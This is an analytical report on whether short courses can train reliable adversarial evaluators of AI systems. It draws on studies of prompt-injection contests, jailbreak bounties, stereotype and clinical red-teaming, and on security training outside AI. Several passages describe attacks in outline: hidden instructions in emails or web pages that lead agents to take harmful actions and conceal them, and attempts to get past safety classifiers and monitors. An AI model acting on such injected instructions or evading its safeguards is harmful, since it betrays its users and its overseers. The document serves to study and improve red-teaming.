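# Can brief training produce reliable adversarial evaluators of AI systems?

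## What adversarial evaluators do and what makes them reliable

In AI red-teaming, people called red-teamers or adversarial evaluators try to make an AI system fail so that they can report the failures. They might get a chatbot to give dangerous advice, or get an AI agent (a system that can take actions such as sending email) to leak a customer's records. Developers use the reports to fix faults before release.

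*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In Cold War simulations in the United States, red represented the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using "red teams" to attack its own classified computer systems. AI developers adopted the term much later, and few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background had heard it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

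Today's red-teamers have varied backgrounds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by who took part, with categories that include expert red-teamers, specialists in other fields, and crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). Some exercises had fewer than a hundred participants, and at least one had a thousand or more. Career specialists can hardly fill an exercise that large, so organisers have an obvious interest in courses that take hours or days. Whether such courses can produce reliable evaluators depends on what the job is and what "reliable" means.

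### Red-teaming, benchmarks and audits

Definitions of red-teaming differ somewhat in scope. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the government has since rescinded the order, but people still use the wording. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed scope or criteria for assessing the work. They would widen the term to include asking whether a system should be built at all. The narrower sense, people trying to make a system fail so that they can report how, is enough for judging what a course can teach.

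A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed list of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. The well-known safety benchmark AdvBench, for example, gives every model the same 520 prompts. Using fixed inputs makes a benchmark easy to repeat and its results easy to compare, but it prevents evaluators from following up on a suspicious answer, as red-teamers can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts the ability to adapt inputs to the particular system as red-teamers' main advantage. Red-teamers can also test more than the model. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes its work as emulating real attacks on whole products, including the software around the model.

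Practitioners do not all see red-teaming the same way. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Twenty thought of red-teaming as a search through a space of possible inputs far too large to cover. The other two treated it as a sorting problem, in which the tester checks outputs against predefined categories of harm. Most of the interviewees were doctoral students, so the split is better evidence about research than about company red teams. The split still matters for training because searching and sorting are different skills.

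Because red-teamers adapt, the results of a red-team exercise depend heavily on who takes part, while benchmark results depend mainly on the test set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a team's make-up and instructions can significantly change what it finds, and that researchers have questioned whether the results are reproducible. This is why evaluators' reliability is of interest in red-teaming, though it is hardly an issue when a script sends the same 520 prompts each time.

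Red-teaming of an AI system usually begins in pre-deployment evaluation, the testing that informs the decision to release it. OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

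In the United States this testing is voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's agreements with major developers, which focus on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. An order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before wider release and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds pressed for mandatory standards and independent testing in October. Such a mandate would require many more testers.

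An audit is a broader, more formal examination of a system or its developer against stated criteria, and other people rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues describe a qualified party examining an organisation's records, technology and claims as well as the behaviour of its models. Red-team findings can be part of the evidence, but they cannot replace the full audit. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) repeats a warning from earlier writers that red-teaming should not be treated as an audit at all, because people who mistake it for one may share less about their vulnerabilities.

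### The five tasks

"Red-teamer" sounds like one job, but it contains at least five, and a short course will not serve them equally well.

Adversarial evaluation starts with what security specialists call threat modelling, which means working out who might attack or misuse the system, what they want, what resources they have and which outcomes would be serious. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams do this badly, concentrating on the model and overlooking easier routes to the same harm, sometimes including an ordinary web search. None of the 99 AI red-teaming papers they examined reported a pre-engagement stage, where a team and its host settle scope and goals, though working teams may take steps that published papers leave out. A course lasting a few days can provide a checklist of questions but not the knowledge needed to answer them,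 and Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in virologists, chemists or psychologists where the risk calls for it.

The evaluator next tries to make the system fail, which is the part the job is best known for. The evaluator tries an input, sees what happens and changes the approach. This looks like the most teachable of the five parts, at least at a basic level, because examples are plentiful, practice takes little time or money, and the system responds within seconds, so a learner gets feedback on every attempt. Early success doesn't show whether the learner could do the same a year later on a different system.

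Evaluators also have to operate the test environment. They must test the right version of the system with the right safeguards switched on, stay within the agreed limits, and keep logs detailed enough for someone else to reproduce what happened. A short course could teach people to use a prepared set-up well, but it would help less when the set-up malfunctions. That may happen often, since Sinha and colleagues describe the available AI red-teaming tools as largely research code that nobody regularly maintains.

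Judging whether an output counts as a failure is difficult. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten test prompts that an earlier study had written as violations of rules on political activities. They found that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. An evaluator who counted every compliant answer as a failure would have reported a high failure rate that meant very little. Automated red-teaming already separates judging from attacking. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one model attacks, another judges and a third is the target. Brief instruction could plausibly teach people to apply a written rule, especially with practice on marked examples, but there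 may be no settled rule to teach where the harm itself is in dispute, as with stereotyping.

The last task is reporting. Sinha and colleagues, drawing on cybersecurity practice, expect a red team to demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the host organisation to work with the team on a remedy. With a template and an afternoon's practice, most people should be able to record what they did so that others can repeat it. Estimating severity requires knowledge of how people will use the system, which raises the same difficulty as the threat model.

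So a short course is most likely to teach people to carry out basic attacks, work in a prepared test environment, apply clear judging rules and write standard reports, and least likely to teach them to decide what to look for. This judgement is based on the nature of the tasks, and only studies of trained people can confirm it. It suggests dividing the work so that experienced staff choose the targets and newly trained evaluators do much of the searching.

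### Four measures of reliability

An evaluator's detection probability is the chance that they find a given serious flaw, if it exists, within the time allowed. The definition includes a time limit because almost anyone will find more in a month than in an afternoon. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real.

Suppose a system has 10 known serious flaws. An evaluator spends a day on it and reports 12 findings, of which 6 are real and distinct, all among the known 10. Then:

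detection = 6 / 10 = 60%

precision = 6 / 12 = 50%

The remaining six reports are false alarms or repeats. A repeat is not exactly false, but somebody has to read it, and giving credit for repeats would let an evaluator raise precision by describing one flaw six times. There is a tradeoff between precision and detection. An evaluator who reported only the most certain finding could reach 100% precision with 10% detection, while one who reported every odd output would probably have higher detection and lower precision. Whether false alarms or missed flaws are worse depends on the use, since false alarms take up the developer's time and missed flaws remain in the released product.

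The 60% is this evaluator's score on one day with one set of flaws, so it is only an estimate of the underlying probability. It also averages over flaws that may differ a great deal. The evaluator might always find the six obvious ones and never find the four subtle ones. The score can be calculated only because someone knew all 10 flaws beforehand, which nobody does on a real system. Testers therefore use planted flaws, which are known faults put into a test system to see who finds them.

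The third measure is agreement between evaluators on the same system. If a second evaluator also finds six of the ten flaws, with 12 reports, the two have identical detection and precision. But if the first found flaws 1 to 6 and the second found flaws 5 to 10, they agree on only two. A client who hired just one of them would get a report that depended largely on which one, whereas hiring both would reveal all ten flaws. Disagreement about where to look can therefore be useful to a team, unlike disagreement about whether a given output is a failure. Brundage and colleagues define inter-rater reliability as the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. This definition fits the judging of outputs well, but it fits the search for flaws less well because each red-teamer produces their own evidence.

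The fourth is calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If the first evaluator marked all 12 findings as 90% certain, half would still be wrong or redundant, and the developer could not tell which to check first. Evaluators' confidence that they have found everything matters at least as much. An evaluator who has found six of ten flaws and says there may well be more is more useful than one who has found as many but believes the search is finished.

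### Why attack success rate is a poor substitute

Many studies report none of these four and instead give an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the system fail in the intended way. This rate is easy to compute, but readers can easily misinterpret it.

In the earlier example of a system with 10 flaws, suppose one evaluator makes 100 attempts and 90 succeed, all by exploiting the same flaw with slightly different wording. The attack success rate is 90%, but the evaluator has detected only 10% of the flaws. A second evaluator also makes 100 attempts, and only 6 succeed, but each exploits a different flaw, so the success rate is 6% and detection is 60%. The second evaluator's work is far more useful to a developer deciding whether to release the system. Similarly, several practitioners who spoke to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that many attacks in their own prompt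 collections can turn out to differ by only a few words.

The rate is also sensitive to how people count. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison between two methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its safety rules forbid. The published rates were 89% and 31%. But the higher figure counted a success if the best of 392 responses was harmful, and the lower one rested on a single response per prompt. An input that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 independent tries with probability

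1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

so much of the gap could come from persistence. Errors in judging distort the rate further. In a constructed example from the same paper, two systems each truly fail on half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge's mistakes lean in different directions, the expected success rates come out at 60% for one system and 46% for the other.

A successful attack is still useful evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", and for that purpose one real failure is enough, however many attempts it took. But a high success rate does not show that the evaluator has looked everywhere. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a method that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models cannot distinguish between them, even if its success rate is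 90%.

### What the title question can mean

Brief training is instruction and guided practice that takes from a few minutes to about 40 hours in total. It includes a half-hour online module or a five-day workshop, but not a degree or a year spent working beside an experienced red team.

"Brief training produces reliable evaluators" can mean that the training helps on average. A fair comparison between trained and untrained people would show whether it does. Suppose untrained people detect 30% of planted flaws and 20 graduates of a course detect 45%. The course helps, and an organisation choosing between courses might not need to know much more.

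It can also mean that each graduate meets a standard, which can't be determined from the average. Those 20 graduates would average 45% if ten of them detected 70% and the other ten detected 20%. If the standard were 60%, the lower-scoring ten would fail, and they would also be doing worse than the typical untrained person. Anyone who certifies evaluators, or assigns a single evaluator to a system, needs the individual scores.

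In the most demanding sense, "reliable" means that others can trust a team's clean result, an evaluation that reports no serious flaw. A team may not earn that trust even if all its members meet the standard. If five evaluators each had a 60% chance of finding a flaw, and their chances were independent, at least one of them would find it about 99% of the time. But if all five took the same course and learned to look in the same places, they may all find the same six of ten flaws and miss the other four. The team would then still find only 60% of the flaws, and adding a sixth graduate of that course would not help.

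## Choosing whom to train

If trainees differ a great deal before a course begins, an organiser might gain more from choosing them well than from improving the teaching. Several recent exercises recorded who took part and what the participants found, and these records at least partly show whether this is true.

### A few people did most of the work

The exercise with the most participants was a three-week public contest in indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent does something its user never asked for. The company Gray Swan AI ran the contest with $40,000 in prizes, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. To succeed, an entrant usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep its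 final reply from revealing the attack. The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (about 3%) succeeded.

The top 50 entrants, about 11% of the field, accounted for roughly 88% of the successes. It is natural to conclude that these 50 were far more skilled than the rest, and Dziemian and colleagues do suggest that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence. But the chart in their appendix that gives this figure also gives the top 50 roughly 88% of the attempts. Applying 88% to both totals gives:

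top 50: 7,610 successes / 239,000 attempts ≈ 3.2%

other 414: 1,038 successes / 32,600 attempts ≈ 3.2%

On these figures, the top 50 averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the others averaged about 79 attempts and 2.5 successes. The top group had many more successes mainly because it made many more attempts.

The calculation is rough. If the true shares were 86% of attempts and 90% of successes, the top 50 would have succeeded on 3.3% of attempts and everyone else on 2.3%, which is a real difference. The 50 people with the most attempts may also differ slightly from the 50 with the most successes. And entrants could choose their targets, so the best attackers may have lowered their success rates by going after the hardest models. So although the contest shows that effort alone could produce most of the concentration of successes, it doesn't show that everyone was equally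 skilled.

The attacks themselves are better evidence that individuals matter. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and described five. The largest contained 63 attacks, which between them worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 came from one person. Three of the other groups also came from one person each. If any of these four people had not taken part, the organisers might have missed an approach that worked widely. But the 63 successes came from what was essentially one idea, which is a good reason not to rank people by their number of successes.

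### What success on an easy target is worth

Dziemian and colleagues also tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model in the contest. Claude Opus 4.5 had been the hardest to break, with an attack success rate of 0.5%. The set included 44 attacks that had broken it, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, 25% to 64% worked on other vulnerable models, but only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5.

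Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training, and that many models share such weaknesses. A simpler reason may also be that people tend to stop once an attack works, so when a crude attack works on a weak model, they have no reason to look for a better one.

This result means that breaking a weak model is poor evidence that someone can break a strong one. It doesn't show that people who practise on weak models will fail on strong ones, because it is about attacks, and people might adapt. Easy targets are still sensible for beginners because they give quick feedback and some encouragement. But a course should move on to harder targets well before the end, because otherwise people will mostly practise methods that fail on the models they are likely to face at work.

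The difficulty of the target can easily hide differences between people. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), 127 remote workers in the United States tried to make OpenAI models break rules such as "never reveal this PIN". Their highest qualifications ranged from high-school diplomas to PhDs, with about half holding bachelor's degrees, and their fields varied. Each took on ten assignments. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% after OpenAI had trained the model to resist, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked its answers.

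The workers made more attempts per task on the harder targets, averaging about 33 on the original model, 52 on the retrained one and 43 on the version with the monitor. Since they all came from the same pool, the fivefold drop in success was presumably due to the targets. If an organiser tested one applicant on the original model and another on the version with the monitor, the difference in their results would reflect the models more than the applicants' skill.

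### People with no security background who found real failures

Two exercises suggest that people from outside the security field can find AI failures without a rare talent for security, at least when the failures involve a subject or social group they know well.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, who are commonly stereotyped as inferior. From 117 volunteers, the researchers chose 20 who had experienced this prejudice. Participants received a 20-minute introduction and optional prompt templates, then spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to produce the stereotype. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 failures. Most struggled at first but improved quickly after their first success.

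The participants knew in detail how the prejudice sounds and where it comes up, for example in job interviews or before a blind date. One participant, a private tutor, built a scenario around what older colleagues had said about parents who wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. This knowledge also affected their judgements. Some answers treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it by their own efforts. Participants consistently judged these harmful, though an outsider might well have taken them for friendly advice. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group and outsiders rated the same conversations, and the group's members rated them as more harmful.

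The 63% success rate should be treated with caution because participants scored their own attempts, mostly against chatbots they already used. It can't be compared with the 3% in the prompt injection contest, because an attempt in this study was a whole conversation, averaging nearly seven exchanges, while an attempt in the contest was a single try at a much narrower goal. The study also had no group of outsiders doing the same task, so it shows that people with lived experience and a short introduction can find failures, but not that they find more than other people would.

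Recruiting people for their painful experiences can also harm them. Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of their reactions. The researchers had already excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested they were at risk.

The second exercise drew on professional knowledge. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 workshop with 46 people, 18 of whom had a clinical background. They worked for about two hours in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert and a mix of technical people. The organisers assumed no experience with language models and began with a short warm-up. Participants asked the kinds of questions that a well-meaning clinician might ask, rather than posing as malicious users,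 and reported any answer that could harm a patient. They found 32 prompts that produced such answers.

In one case, a participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described the second spine as much straighter. In another, the model recommended a total knee replacement for a 79-year-old whose symptoms pointed to sciatica or an inflamed bursa, neither of which is a good reason for that operation. Most lay readers would have found the second answer thorough and sensible. The clinicians contributed both by knowing what a realistic question looks like and by recognising a plausible answer as wrong. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* groups this workshop with exercises in which people evaluated outputs, although the workshop's participants also wrote the prompts.

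Most of the failures were reproducible. When the organisers repeated the prompts two to four months later, the problem recurred in 27 of 37 checks on the model where a group had first reported it. The pattern of transfer between models also resembled the contest's. GPT-4o shared only 4 of the 14 problems that groups had found solely on other models, while each of the other models shared more than half of the problems first found elsewhere.

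Balazadeh and colleagues point out that the groups recorded harmful answers but not adequate ones, so nobody can calculate how often the models failed. Every group also had a clinician. It seems very likely that the clinicians made a large difference, but without a group that lacked one, the workshop's results don't show how large.

### Does prior experience predict success?

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a new safeguard in which separate models monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material about weapons. To test it, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past it with a method that worked across ten forbidden questions.

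About 800 people applied. The application form asked about their experience and included open questions, and an AI model scored the answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, mostly the highest scorers, and about 183 of them became active. Those invited described themselves as newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bug-bounty hunters (people who earn their living from rewards for finding flaws). Most had some experience getting past AI safeguards.

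The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours per active participant, and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When Anthropic required detail similar to an unrestricted model's, the best participant answered six questions across all of their own reports.

Sharma and colleagues report these outcomes by report, person and question, but not by experience or application score. Those comparisons might not have shown much. The safeguard was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and when nearly everyone fails, good and mediocre attackers get similar scores. Anthropic had also screened out most of the people whose applications looked weak, which left less variation to study.

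The other exercises don't show whether an experienced red-teamer is several times better than a newcomer or only slightly better. Dziemian and colleagues say that entrants' experience varied, but do not relate it to their results. Guo and colleagues give success rates by target but not by kind of worker. Kim and colleagues come closest, with a correlation of 0.488 between participants' sensitivity to bias and their number of successful attacks, but with only 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.77. Participants also judged their own attempts, so the correlation could have arisen only because more sensitive participants were readier to call an answer harmful.

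The missing analysis would not be hard to do. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) collected 38,961 attacks. It charted how many attempts each person made and, separately, estimated how effective each person was, with a margin of error. Organisers who also asked about prior experience could compare that experience with effectiveness, without counting the number of attempts. Anthropic and Gray Swan AI may already have much of the data needed.

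### Why concentrated success does not rule out training

If a few people have nearly all the successes, that is weak evidence that the skill is rare and can't be taught in a short course, because those people may have made more attempts. Suppose ten people each succeed on 3% of their attempts. One makes 1,000 attempts and the other nine make 20 each. The first person can expect 30 successes and the other nine about 5 in total, so one person gets about 85% of the successes with no more skill than anyone else.

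Prizes can make this worse. Someone who succeeds early, perhaps by luck, has a reason to continue, while someone who fails for an hour may decide they won't win. People also select themselves. In the interviews for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), professional red-teamers were looking for ways a model fails, whereas hobbyists often wanted to make it obey. An open contest probably attracts plenty of people who enjoy that challenge and have free time, and fewer who would be patient and careful on a paid assignment.

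Training could still be useful even if skill is concentrated in a few people. Suppose five people detect 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 70% of the flaws in a system, and a course adds 15 percentage points to each person's rate. The average rises from 34% to 49%, but their ranking and the gaps between them stay the same. The best performers may also owe much of their skill to practice, since 4,800 attempts provide a lot of it.

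One result from the contest counts against the idea that people improve quickly just by trying. On each model, total successes rose in a nearly straight line as attempts accumulated. If entrants had become much better with practice, the lines should have curved upwards. Some did become steeper for a while, possibly after someone found an approach that worked widely. A move to harder scenarios or the arrival of new entrants could have hidden some improvement. Still, the straight lines suggest that practice alone may teach people rather slowly, though they don't show how much instruction would have helped.

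An organisation could work out how to divide its budget between selection and training by testing all its applicants, training a random half and then testing everyone again. If the course raised detection rates by 5 percentage points and applicants differed by 40, it would make sense to choose carefully and spend little on teaching. The organisation could admit almost anyone willing to learn if the course added 25 points and applicants differed by only 10.

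### A selection procedure

Until someone runs that experiment, a reasonable procedure is to give applicants a short work-sample test, match their knowledge to the risk being evaluated, and choose a team with mixed backgrounds. None of the studies above tested this combination, but each supports part of it.

For the work sample, all applicants should attack the same targets for the same length of time and be paid for it. This removes most of the differences in effort that make contest results hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues' participants often stalled until their first success, and 14 of the 20 found 45 minutes too short, so an unscored warm-up followed by about 90 minutes of testing seems sensible. Assessors should count distinct, real failures and record false reports separately. Planting known flaws in the targets makes this scoring much easier.

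The targets should vary in difficulty. Suppose applicants face ten equally hard tasks and each has a 36% chance of success on every task, which is roughly what Guo and colleagues' workers achieved on the easiest model. By luck alone, about 18% of these identical applicants would solve either fewer than two tasks or more than five. With the hardest target, where the success rate was 7.1%, the chance of solving none of the ten would be

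(1 − 0.071)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

so nearly half of perfectly average applicants would score zero. A short sample can identify people who are clearly unsuited to the work, but it can't reliably rank those with similar scores.

A separate exercise should test domain knowledge. In the medical workshop, the groups began by asking a clinician to describe their daily work and where a language model might fit into it. An applicant could do the same for their own field, explain what a dangerous answer would look like, and then judge a set of prepared answers, some wrong in ways only a specialist would notice. Someone who does well on this exercise but badly at attacking models may still be the right person to judge outputs. Applicants for work on distressing material should also know what they will see and be able to withdraw without losing pay.

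The highest individual scorers don't necessarily make the best team, since they may all have found the same flaws. A lower scorer who found flaws they missed can add more. Originality also matters more now, because an automated attacker, *GPT-Red* (2026), has outperformed human red-teamers on scenarios from the same contest, but its developers acknowledge that people may still find kinds of attack it would not try.

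Finally, the organiser should keep the selection scores and compare them with what each trainee later finds. Admitting a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cut-off would help. Anthropic took mostly the highest scorers, so its results can't show whether the people it turned away would have done worse.

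## Choosing a course: what short security training changes

Most of the evidence on short security courses comes from outside AI, in studies of security staff, programmers and office workers. The studies whose tasks most resemble red-teaming have weak designs, and the best-designed trials involve a rather different task.

### Two hours of threat modelling in New York

New York City Cyber Command defends the city government's computer systems. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught a method of threat modelling to 25 of its staff, more than a third of the workforce, as they report in *The Battle for New York*. Threat modelling is the first of a red-teamer's five tasks. None of the staff had used such a method before, but they had an average of nearly 15 years' experience in IT and security.

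The method, Center of Gravity, comes from military planning. The user states an objective, lists everything that supports it, and picks out the one asset on which the rest depend. The user then works out what that asset does, what it needs to do that, and what could take those things away. Finally, the user considers who or what could exploit each weakness, including careless colleagues as well as hackers, and writes a plan to prevent it.

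The training took two hours. In a one-hour class, an instructor worked through an example about the Galactic Empire from Star Wars, and the staff then worked on an example about a fictional online shop without help. Later, each person had a one-hour session with a researcher in which they applied the method to their own job. The researcher repeated people's points back to them but added no ideas. The staff finished the analysis in 37 minutes on average.

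Two of the organisation's senior leaders then rated the work together, without knowing whose it was. They judged that all 25 people had identified real vulnerabilities and that 24 of the 25 plans would deal with the threats. A rating of "somewhat likely" to be accurate was enough, which is a fairly low standard, and 12 of the 25 lists of vulnerabilities got no higher than that. Nine plans were not detailed enough to put into practice. One analyst proposed testing a backup set-up and otherwise wrote only "Better change control. Better roll back procedures."

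After 30 days, 20 of the 25 said they used ideas from the training in their daily work. Of the other five, four said they were too busy and one wanted more practice. After 120 days, Cyber Command had adopted eight new kinds of protection from the plans, and Stevens and colleagues could measure the results of three. A second login step stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. New monitoring software on 1,331 devices picked up 541 attempted intrusions. A 24-hour trial of a bug bounty revealed three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server.

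These are impressive results for two hours of training, but the study had no control group, so nobody knows what the staff would have done without it. Extra login steps are standard advice, and Cyber Command might have introduced them anyway. The staff also had an uninterrupted hour to think about their own systems, with an attentive listener and managers interested in the outcome, which might have produced many of the same proposals without any special method. The number of intrusion attempts, 541, depends mostly on how many devices had the new software and how busy the attackers were, so it is a poor measure of what the staff learned.

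Seventeen outside researchers found the three server vulnerabilities through a bug bounty that a member of staff had recommended. The training may have led that person to make a good decision about who should look for flaws, which is valuable, but it didn't turn them into someone who finds flaws.

The ratings have a similar limitation. The leaders judged whether the threats people had written down were real, which is close to measuring precision, but they couldn't measure detection without a list of threats that people should have found. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) sets out a plan for experiments that would measure detection. Students would get about three hours of training and then analyse a home monitoring system, and the researchers would compare their answers with a reference analysis. The plan has no results, but it cites earlier studies in which experts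 covered the categories of threat fairly evenly while non-experts concentrated on a few, such as tampering and information leaks. A panel that reads only what people have written could easily miss such uneven coverage.

The New York study complicates the earlier judgement that a short course is least likely to teach people what to look for, because its staff produced sensible threat models after two hours. But they already knew their systems well, and the method mainly gave them an order in which to think. The same might work for clinicians about to test a medical chatbot, but it would probably do much less for someone new to both medicine and AI. Stevens and colleagues found no significant advantage for people with more experience or education, but with only 25 people they could have missed a large one, and even the administrative staff knew the organisation.

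### Courses for programmers

Secure-coding courses teach programmers to avoid writing software that attackers can exploit. Like red-teaming, this requires knowing how systems fail. Companies have offered such courses for years, so one might expect good evidence on whether they work.

Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024), in *Training Developers to Code Securely*, looked for research whose main purpose was to measure this and found none. They also surveyed 962 developers, of whom 381 (about 40%) said they had been offered training relevant to security or privacy. Only 220 of those described training that had anything to do with secure coding. Some of the others had received general office training, such as how to avoid deceptive emails. One developer had missed the course because of project deadlines, and another called theirs "Less than useless". Ryan and colleagues publicised the survey mainly through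 social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, but the responses show that developers can be offered security training without being taught secure coding.

The studies that touch on effectiveness reach different conclusions, sometimes from the same data. In a contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It, teams wrote software and then attacked each other's. Some contestants had taken a related online course. The organisers' 2016 paper reported that the course seemed to make a large difference to security, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Two 2020 papers reported no significant effect, and one concluded that security training probably had a small impact at most. Researchers who cited that paper in a later literature review asked why education "is not working".

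Ryan and colleagues correctly object that a statistically non-significant result doesn't prove the course had no effect, and that some contestants in the comparison group may have learned secure coding elsewhere. But the contest can't show that the course worked either, because those who took it may already have been more motivated or more capable.

A small randomized study avoids that problem. In *Cyber Security Training 2.0*, Huber, Kohlegger and colleagues taught 28 people about SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for ordinary text. One group received only theory, and the other received the same theory plus hands-on exercises. Both groups answered the same questions before and after the training.

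The group with exercises gained an average of 5.86 points, compared with 2.21 for the other group. But the paper gives the maximum score as five, so something is wrong with these figures. They may include questions on a second type of attack, which the original study also covered. The gap between the groups is large enough that practice probably helped, but it is uncertain by how much.

Only one of the five questions tested transfer, the use of a skill on unfamiliar problems. On this question, the group with exercises gained an average of 0.79 points and the theory group 0.64, a difference that was not significant. If each group had 14 people, as these averages suggest, their total gains differed by two points. A single question is weak evidence about whether exercises improve transfer, but the result is still a concern for red-teaming because evaluators will rarely face the exact systems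 on which they practised.

### Nearly 20,000 hospital employees

Much larger and better trials exist of training against phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to get people to click a link or reveal a password. Many employers send fake phishing emails to their staff and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports a trial of this approach at UC San Diego Health, a large medical organisation. More than 19,500 employees were sent one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a page of general advice, a page of advice about the email they had just fallen for, or a general or specific version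 of an interactive question-and-answer exercise, depending on their group.

Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, people in the control group clicked about 14% of the time and people in the training groups about 12%. The difference of 1.7 percentage points was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of people fell for a message about resetting an Outlook password, while almost 31% fell for one about vacation policy.

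One reason for the small difference is that few people in the training groups received much training. Only people who clicked saw the material, and roughly 43% never did over the eight months. People completed only 24% of the training sessions and ended more than half within ten seconds. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people were getting tired of the training, since completion was about as low the first time as it was later. The trial is therefore a good test of a common workplace policy, but it tells us little about what people learn when they study the material.

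People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who received interactive training but did not complete it. This difference may not be the true effect of the training, because the organisation randomly assigned people to types of training but let them decide whether to finish. People who finish an optional security exercise may be more careful with email anyway.

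Ho and colleagues think that learning explains at least some of the difference. They argue that if completers were simply more careful people, those who completed the static pages should also have done better, and they did not. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because completing the interactive version may have been a better sign that someone was careful. It required an answer to every question, whereas a static page only required clicking a button at the bottom.

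Other randomized trials give results in the same range. Ho and colleagues summarise two by Daniele Lain and colleagues. In the first, a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees, people who received training clicked more often than those who received none. The second, smaller trial found a slight improvement, but emails that only warned people about the consequences of failing worked just as well, which suggests that the benefit came from the reminder rather than the lesson. An earlier trial led by Deanna Caputo found no significant difference. On this evidence, showing people a training page after they click ranges from slightly harmful to slightly helpful.

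### Why records without a control group mislead

Employers usually judge these programmes from their own records, with no control group. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed such records from 17 fake email campaigns that a university ran on 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. The average employee received about ten of the emails. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. A manager might conclude that the training had backfired, since everyone who clicked had also seen a training page.

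Most of the gap, however, seems to exist because some employees are consistently more likely to click than others. After adjusting for these differences and for people's earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The range is wide because their two methods account for the differences between people in different ways. Neither estimate isolates the effect of training, because the university had no comparison group that clicked without then seeing a training page.

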